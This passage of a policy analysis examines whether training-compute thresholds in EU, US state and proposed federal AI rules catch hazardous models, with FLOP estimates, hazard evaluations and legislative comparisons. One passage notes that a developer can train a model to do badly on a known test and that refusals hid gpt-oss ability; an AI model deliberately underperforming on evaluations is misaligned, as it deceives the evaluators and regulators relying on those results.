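The agent software in the table of enhancements let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 on a programming test, even though GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train. For some tasks, the compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and carried out chemical experiments. No amount of extra pretraining would match that connection, because a model that can only write text can't operate a machine.

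Scaffolding, the software built around a model, adds nothing to the model's training compute, but the line between scaffolding and training has become less clear. Cursor trains its Composer models on long coding tasks in which they have to choose tools, and it trained one of them to summarise its own progress when its context window fills up. DeepSeek generated large numbers of artificial agent tasks to train V3.2 in similar skills. Post-training compute therefore now reflects some of the skill that once came entirely from scaffolding, but still not improvements to the scaffolding itself.

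Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. This favours compute thresholds. If it still holds for the most dangerous tasks, giving a weak model a browser and a long time to work won't be enough to make it dangerous.

### Whether cost limits who benefits

Defenders of thresholds can answer much of this. Inference also takes compute, so the people who get the most out of a model will be those who can pay for that compute. OpenAI already charges ten times as much for access to the versions that use the most inference. If a developer does enough reinforcement learning to change a model's capabilities greatly, a cumulative compute total that includes post-training will go up.

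The argument about cost holds for the best performance available at any one time, but it is weaker for a fixed level of danger, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models and that models below some size may never make good agents.

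The argument about cumulative totals assumes that one developer does all the training. Suppose Kimi K2.5 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as Kimi K2 seems to have. If that was 15% of the compute used for Composer 2.5, the total was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, although the model Moonshot released was well below it. A cumulative total could include that increase if someone were required to add Cursor's compute to Moonshot's. It would be of little use for detecting smaller additions. Adding 10%, the most that Epoch AI thinks o1 needed, would raise Kimi K2.5's total only from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

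Open weights also let one skilled group publish a fine-tuned version or good agent software that everyone else can use without paying to develop it. Each user then pays only for the inference compute their own task needs, which came to less than $50 in AISI's simulated attacks with open-weight models. Hundreds of people could attempt attacks like these without any of them buying enough compute to attract attention.

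Cloud companies could watch for this kind of misuse. Ansari finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 proposed methods for governing inference. This assessment assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user isn't very skilled, so it is little reassurance about someone who modifies an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware.

The reply still holds in part, mostly for a limited time and for certain kinds of task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, so the companies with the strongest models keep only a short lead. The lead may last longer on tasks that need broad factual knowledge, which seems to depend most on scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks, but its developers say it still had less world knowledge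 than the leading closed models, which they attribute to its smaller total training compute.

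## Which known models the thresholds catch and miss

The same model can fall above or below a threshold depending on which computation its developer has to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts toward the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines.

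### What goes into the total

As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining and fine-tuning. Text counts each time the model is trained on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

Developers also count the compute they use to generate artificial training data, including the data they throw away, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and its developer keeps the best trillion to train a new model. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token:

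2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The new model would be 80% of the way to the European threshold before its own training began.

The most important exclusion is in distillation, where a developer counts the compute for training the student model but not the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls this the "distillation loophole". Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

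Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its student took 3 × 10^24. Under the Commission's rule, the student is well below the European threshold unless the teacher generated an enormous amount of text for it. If the teacher's training also counted, the student's total would be 5.3 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold. A draft of the guidelines did count the teacher's training, and Casper and colleagues supported that, but the Commission dropped it from the final version. Leaving it out probably makes false negatives more common.

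Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer spends on the way to the finished system, with exemptions for freely available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society. The two approaches compare as follows:

| Compute used for | European guidelines | Casper and colleagues' principles |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Counts | Exempt if it adds no capability |
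| Generating private training data | Counts | Counts |
| Training a private teacher model | Need not count | Counts |
| Discarded training runs | Need not count if they only taught the staff something | Counts |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Need not count | Exempt |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Need not count | Counts |
| Training the open-weight model that the developer started from | Counts | Exempt, unless the same developer released it recently |

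The last row affects Cursor's Composer 2.5, because Moonshot did part of the training. Leaving out Moonshot's share would lower the estimated total from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^25. The model would exceed the European threshold either way, although the Commission has separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model.

Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost. A developer can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute, or have a model write it, which is cheaper but uses a lot of compute. With both thresholds, a developer trying to stay under one would be more likely to cross the other.

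Neither approach has a separate item for inactive parameters. The Commission offers the 6ND formula only for some "dense" models, in which every token passes through the whole network. For other designs, developers multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model should count.

Developers can choose their own estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A model that its developer estimates at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore exceed the European threshold even if the developer followed the estimation rules.

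### Estimating compute from chip-hours

When a developer hasn't published the amount of training text, outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the speed the chips reach in practice, as a share of their peak speed. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

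OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 7.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. OpenAI doesn't say what fraction of peak speed the chips reached or which format it used for pretraining, so the estimate of training compute is a range.

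| Utilisation | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The lower part of the range seems more likely. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND formula, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would mean about 98 trillion training tokens, nearly three times Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion, and 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP would mean about 245 trillion. OpenAI says only that it used "trillions" of tokens.

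All six estimates are below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To reach it in 2.1 million chip-hours, OpenAI would have needed to train with 8-bit numbers at 67% utilisation. But those hours are listed under pretraining, so they may leave out some or all of the later reinforcement learning.

### Two models near the European threshold

DeepSeek V4-Pro is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek gives the amount of pretraining text as more than 32 trillion tokens:

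6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 6% below the threshold, but "more than" makes the reported token count a minimum, and training on 34 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold. Post-training could also make up the difference. DeepSeek used over 10% as much compute to post-train V3.2 as to pretrain it, and the same share for V4-Pro would bring its total to about 1.03 × 10^25.

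DeepSeek could argue that some of that post-training does not count. It first trained separate expert versions of the model for different subjects, then distilled them into one. The European guidelines do not require counting the compute used to train a teacher model, even when the teacher is a version of the same model. Excluding the expert versions' training might keep the total below the threshold. Casper and colleagues' principles would include that training. If a regulator counted all 1.6 trillion parameters, pretraining alone would total 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold.

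Counting only pretraining, Reflection AI's Beam is further from the European threshold, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its reinforcement learning then used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, more than three times the total OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b. If the chips were H100s using 16-bit numbers, Beam would exceed the threshold at a utilisation of about 27%. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because they wait for the model to finish long attempts, so Beam could be on either side of the threshold. It is more likely to have exceeded it if the chips were faster than H100s.

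A regulator with access to the companies' records, which outsiders lack, could settle both cases. But even regulators have little means of checking those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

### How many models are above the thresholds

The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI, which has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 probably took less, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they took that much. The list stops with models from mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher.

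Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate. For most of the nine, including Llama 3.1 405B, the developers published enough about parameters and training text to calculate compute directly. Another fourteen models have low-precision estimates, and the remaining ten are classed as speculative. Eight of those ten have no compute figure, and Epoch AI inferred that they were above 10^25 FLOP from their performance and the amount of hardware their developers had.

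Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several closed models from their benchmark scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models whose compute it knew. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24. Both errors would move a model from below the European threshold to above it.

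Estimates made this way can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on the assumption that it does. If a company trained an unusually good model with little compute, the method would overestimate the model's compute because of its high scores. A model that the threshold had missed would then look like one it had caught.

The opposite can happen with inefficient models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate based on its scores. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10^26, and the "Secret Sauce" study used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27. The highest estimate is more than sixty times the lowest. All three estimates put GPT-4.5 above the European threshold, but no one outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether it is above the American one.

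Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI projects that if growth continues at its current rate, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The American threshold would cover about as many models in 2027 as the European one did in mid-2025. These projections include only models that Epoch AI considers notable, so the true numbers could be larger.

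### Compute and hazard, model by model

The next table lists each model's estimated training compute and what developers or government evaluators have concluded about the model. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's levels for hazardous capability. Where the developer published the parameter and token counts, the compute estimate is 6ND (6 × active parameters × training tokens). Dashes mark missing evidence.

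| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 to 7.5 × 10^24 | Chip-hours | No | No | Below High, even after hostile retraining | Below High, even after hostile retraining |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | At least 3 × 10^24 | 6ND for the original V3 | No | No | – | Well behind the best US models |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 plus reinforcement learning | 6ND | Unclear | No | Limited, compared with other open-weight models | – |
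| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 plus post-training | 6ND | Unclear | No | – | 32% on hacking challenges (GPT-5.5: 71%) |
| o3 | – | Performance and hardware, speculative | Probably | – | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27 | Conflicting outside estimates | Yes | Unclear | – | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models, speculative | Yes | Unclear | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution | – |
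| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time and hardware | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | – | – | – | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | – | – | – | Can attack small, weakly defended networks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | – | – | – | Kept from general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | – | Critical |

The cyber entries for o3 and GPT-4.5 follow from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in 2026, was the first model it treated as High in that category. The judgements on Chinese models come from government evaluators. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability, roughly level with GPT-5.

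CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes a biology test that measures how readily and fully the model answers sensitive questions, which is evidence about its safeguards. The test doesn't check whether the answers are right, so it doesn't measure the model's knowledge of biology.

Data are missing for some of the models that matter most. The two models with the most serious cyber judgements, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, have no compute figure. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can count its parameters, but can't tell from the download how much text its developer trained it on. Grok-3 has the best-supported compute figure of any model above 10^26 FLOP, but both of its hazard columns are empty.

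### Counting the errors

Counting the thresholds' errors requires a definition of "hazardous", and this evidence supports two. Under the first, which relies on developers' own decisions, a model is hazardous if its developer placed it at a high level of biological or cyber capability, applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule that level out, or withheld the model for that reason. Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra meet this definition. The developers of gpt-oss-120b, Beam and o3 decided that those models did not meet it.

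The other definition is based on knowledge and counts a model as hazardous if it scores above experts on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens. In Reflection AI's comparison, gpt-oss-120b, Beam, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all did.

| Definition of hazardous | Threshold | Hazardous models caught | False positives | False negatives | Hazardous, but no compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
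| Developer's decision | 10^25 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer's decision | 10^26 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Score on pathogen questions | 10^25 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Score on pathogen questions | 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The European threshold does fairly well when judged by the developers' decisions. It catches Claude Opus 4 and misses no model known to be hazardous, but it also catches o3 and perhaps Beam. The American threshold might miss Claude Opus 4, because Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training compute ranges from below to above 10^26 FLOP.

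If a model counts as dangerous when it beats experts on the pathogen questions, the European threshold certainly misses gpt-oss-120b and may also miss Beam and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while the American threshold misses all three. Neither threshold produces false positives under this definition, but only because every model in the comparison beat the experts, so none could count as harmless.

Neither definition is clearly right. The first depends on standards that differ between companies, and Beam's rating might have been different a year earlier because it is relative to other open-weight models. The second probably classifies too many models as hazardous because it is based only on written questions.

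Kimi K3 fits neither definition of cyber risk well, because the evidence doesn't include Moonshot's view of its hazards. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A regulator worried about small businesses or local hospitals might call that hazardous, while one worried about national infrastructure might not. If Kimi K3 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, the European threshold would miss a cyber hazard by the first regulator's standard but not by the second's.

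A developer's evaluation of its model can also differ from an independent one. By DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro was about as capable as models released two months before it. CAISI, which included some non-public tests, found it level with a model released eight months before it. Developers may choose benchmarks on which their models do well, and models may have seen public test questions during training. Self-reported scores therefore probably make the Chinese models look more dangerous relative to American ones than they are.

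### What a larger sample would change

Twelve models are too few to estimate an error rate, and they aren't a random sample. Most were tested because they attracted attention, which favours strong and recent models. A complete list would almost certainly contain more false positives.

Seven models on Epoch AI's list of 33 would alone raise the European threshold's false positives from one or two to eight or nine. Four of them, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1, are older and generally weaker than o3, so if o3 was below OpenAI's High level, they presumably were too. The other three, Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora, generate video. They can do harm in other ways, such as producing convincing fakes, but they can't explain a failed virology experiment or write an exploit.

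Even that is probably an undercount, because Epoch AI found some of its candidates by looking for high benchmark scores. This kind of search would tend to miss false positives, such as a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that performed too poorly to appear near the top of a leaderboard.

False negatives are harder to count, because thousands of models fall below 10^25 FLOP and developers test few of them for biological or cyber abilities. The first row of the error table shows no false negatives, but that result is based on one well-tested model below the threshold, gpt-oss-120b, which did not reach OpenAI's High level. OpenAI tried hard to make that model dangerous, so the result is useful evidence, but it dates from August 2025. Nobody has published a similar attempt on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which may also be below the threshold and benefited from about eight more months of progress.

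The order of events is more favourable to thresholds. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, more than two years before Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, only three months before. If Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is right, a regulator who examined every model above 10^26 FLOP would have examined very few before reaching the first one whose developer couldn't rule out serious help with biological weapons. A threshold is supposed to give this kind of early warning, but this is only one case, and its compute figure is speculative.

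The Commission should be able to count false positives better than any outsider. Developers have to notify it when a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how they calculated it. The Commission could compare those totals with the results of the tests that developers have to run. It has no such advantage in counting false negatives, because developers don't have to notify it about models that stay below the threshold.

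## How laws and proposals use compute, alone and with other tests

Most lawmakers who have adopted a compute threshold have paired it with a second criterion, usually the developer's revenue. The strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both. Adding a revenue requirement can therefore only shorten the list of covered models, which reduces false positives but does not catch any dangerous models that the compute threshold misses.

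### Thresholds in law

California's legislature passed an early compute-based bill, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Critics complained that ordinary models would cross the threshold as computing got cheaper, so legislators limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

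Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The same money buys more compute as chips improve, so a cost floor works like a compute threshold that rises by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The largest training runs have been growing much faster, and the floor would therefore soon have covered models behind the frontier as well.

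Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The bill's cost floor did not address this concern, because it could only exempt more models.

California's later law, SB 53, keeps the 10^26 threshold. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, it counts both integer and floating-point operations, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor and also covered distilled models. In March 2026, legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois' SB 315 and the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, also match that wording. New York's change simplified its law but removed the provision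 on distilled models, which are one of the most likely sources of false negatives.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act is thus the only rule in the table below with a formal way to cover a risky model that the compute threshold misses, although someone first has to notice the model.

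Rebuttal also has a weakness, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A developer might win an exemption for a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens because other companies' models are far more capable overall.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter use of compute in 2025. Under their bill, developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have to put them through a federal testing programme before release. The duties in the state laws are lighter. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes all three as transparency legislation. (Anthropic, his company, supported them.)

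| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | Second criterion | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | None | Reports to the government on security and testing |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | Notification, testing, risk assessment |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million in compute cost | Safety plans, duty of reasonable care |
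| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | Disclosure of safety procedures, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | 10^26 | As in California | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 10^26 | As in California | Similar to California |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed 2025 | 10^26 | None | Federal testing before release |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposed June 2026 | 10^25 | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Independent testing, public reports, possible limits on release |

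These thresholds are hard to keep current. Maldonado notes that the Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. American agencies may also have less room to reinterpret an old definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points to the end of *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress would probably have to say explicitly that an agency may change the threshold.

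### The dispute over 10^25

The last row of the table became the subject of a public argument in late 2026. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. A developer would be covered if it met this condition, where C is the training compute of a model it develops, R its yearly revenue from AI and S its yearly spending on AI research and development:

C > 10^25 FLOP and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

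By October, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill. A spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* said the bill represents the framework's proposals.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, objected on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Amodei renewed his call for legislation on 30 November, and Sacks replied the same day. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and that smaller companies would find compliance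 costs harder to absorb.

The factor of 100 is plausible, but nobody can confirm it because the leading companies don't publish their training compute. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. If the largest runs then kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, closer to 800 times the proposed threshold. But most of the leading models up to September 2025 seem to have used less than six times the threshold.

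By the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, lowering the compute threshold from the American figure to the European one would roughly double the number of models covered at the end of 2028, a much smaller change than the gap in compute between the two thresholds.

Sacks has a stronger case about startups if one looks at compute alone. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* listed as an advantage of compute thresholds that they would automatically exempt small developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That no longer holds at 10^25. A training run of that size might now cost about $4 million, if the cost Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 has fallen in line with the price of computation. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but a well-funded startup could afford it.

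The money criteria address most of Sacks's objection. A company that spends $4 million on a training run is far below the $1 billion criterion for research spending, so it would be covered only if it had $500 million in AI revenue. The remarks EconoTimes reports concern only the compute figure. The bill may not keep the money criteria, however. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes them to the June framework and describes the bill as an early, private draft. If Anthropic left them out of the bill, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

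He did say "eventually," and a startup with $50 million in AI revenue that tripled every year would pass $500 million in a little over two years, though by then it would hardly be a small company. The bigger uncertainty is whose compute counts. The framework covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't specify whether that includes a company that trains somebody else's model further, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. If hundreds of companies adapted a 5 × 10^25 FLOP open-weight model for their own products, and each counted as a developer of a model above the threshold, only the financial criteria would keep the smaller ones out. Many established software companies might be covered. "Most of Silicon Valley" still looks like an exaggeration, since a company that only pays to use another company's model wouldn't be covered.

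### What the threshold is for

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the threshold is for. Sacks judges it by whether it still marks the frontier, and 10^25 FLOP is plainly too low for that. Anthropic says it based its criteria on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. A threshold chosen that way should sit well below the frontier, because a capability that first took 10^27 FLOP to reach might take only 10^25 two to four years later, depending on how fast methods improve.

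The revenue and spending criteria are hard to justify on safety grounds. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can be dangerous, it is just as dangerous when a startup trains it. Beam, the open-weight model that did best on questions about human pathogens, may have passed 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's rule exempts startups to spare them the cost of complying, so it wouldn't require testing of Beam if Reflection AI earned less than $500 million and spent less than $1 billion on research.

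One can defend the exemption as a practical compromise. Large companies can afford outside evaluators, and if they usually reach a dangerous capability first, testing their models gives everyone else some warning. But this is an argument for monitoring the most advanced models, and it would support a threshold of 10^26 operations about as well.

Anthropic also writes that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models "may fall" over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. If anything, this is too cautious, since algorithmic progress is already reducing the FLOP needed. The framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least annually. To keep the threshold tied to a fixed capability, the agency might have to divide it by between three and ten at every review.

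### Testing capability directly

Maldonado would have Congress direct CAISI to write and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This approach directly addresses lawmakers' concerns and avoids most of the argument over synthetic data, teacher models and inactive parameters.

The first difficulty with covering only models that have a dangerous capability is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing rules apply to it. A regulator could ask every developer to run a short screening test, but thousands of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are released, and their developers range from large companies to graduate students.

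Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the value of regulating frontier AI is that it helps governments discover which properties are dangerous and notice when they emerge. A rule that takes effect only once a model has a known dangerous property would come too late for that. This argument seems right for hazards nobody has defined yet, but it is less persuasive for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where evaluators already have fairly specific ideas of what to look for.

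The cost of a test depends on how much it is supposed to prove. Asking a model a set of written questions about virology is cheap, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could use the answers. The large laboratory trial of novices did measure that, but newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results came out. Cyber tests fall in between, since a simulated network can take months to build but is then fairly cheap to use.

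Sacks has a related objection that mandatory testing before release would cause delays. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes him calling such testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Delay is a real risk if a single agency has to clear every model. Anthropic would let qualified private evaluators do the work, but developers may then hire the least demanding ones, which the company calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign good ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

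A test can also fail to draw out what the model can do. An evaluator who sets too small a token budget will see a weaker model than a patient attacker would. Refusals can also hide ability, which happened with gpt-oss, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that these evaluators didn't find it with the budget and tools they used.

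### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers instead of selected models. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level. The developers would be identified by something like their total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten companies in the United States work at the frontier.

A company-based rule covers some models that a threshold for individual models would miss. A threshold that caught GPT-4.5 might have missed GPT-5, but a rule that covered OpenAI would have applied to both. It would also cover conduct not tied to any one model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

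They also argue that training compute will get harder to define. If models keep learning after release, and all the compute used to run them counts as training, almost any popular model will eventually cross the threshold. A company might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design using less than 10^26 FLOP. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model is covered too, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. States might decide differently, so a model could be covered in New York but not in California. Developers would also have a reason to exploit the definitions, and regulators would have a reason to audit developers' training runs.

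A spending threshold also raises accounting problems, because a company must decide which salaries and chips count as AI research spending. These problems matter less for the largest developers, which spend far more than the threshold.

The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, takes a similar approach. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". California's revenue test and Anthropic's financial criteria already include part of this approach, but each also requires a model above a compute threshold.

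Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is weak on models made outside the large companies. It excludes systems that perform one specific task, so it offers little on specialised biological models. Evo 2 came from a research institute, and a protein-design tool rated Red in the Global Risk Index could come from a university laboratory with a modest grant. A small company could also fine-tune a powerful open-weight model without spending enough to be covered. Even within a covered company, spending doesn't show which models are dangerous, so a regulator would still have to test them.

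### Selection by officials

The federal government currently has no fixed compute threshold. Under the executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary testing, the Director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered frontier models". The Director can in principle designate a small model that worries the intelligence agencies without waiting for a threshold change.

The arrangement seems to have become less voluntary than it sounds. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on "unspecified criteria". In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the current practice as, in effect, approval before release. CNA reports that the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

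A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but it cannot know what an official will decide. If the criteria are unpublished, outsiders cannot count the errors or tell a safety judgement from a political one. Anthropic, which has had such decisions go against it, proposes that an agency hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard and that developers be able to challenge the agency in court. Under its draft bill, only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model.

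Three bills before Congress in December would replace discretion with formal regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

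The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit the growth of a model's capabilities or of the inputs to its development. Compute is one of those inputs, so a regulator could limit it to slow development, as well as use it to choose which models to test. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall by a factor of between 5 and about 32.

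Sacks prefers to rely on the companies. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and argued that they already face enormous product liability if a model enables a damaging cyberattack. Liability requires no threshold or queue, and it gives a rich company a good reason to be careful. But companies pay only after the harm, and a small developer whose model helped cause mass casualties could never pay the damages.

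### Compute first, then a test

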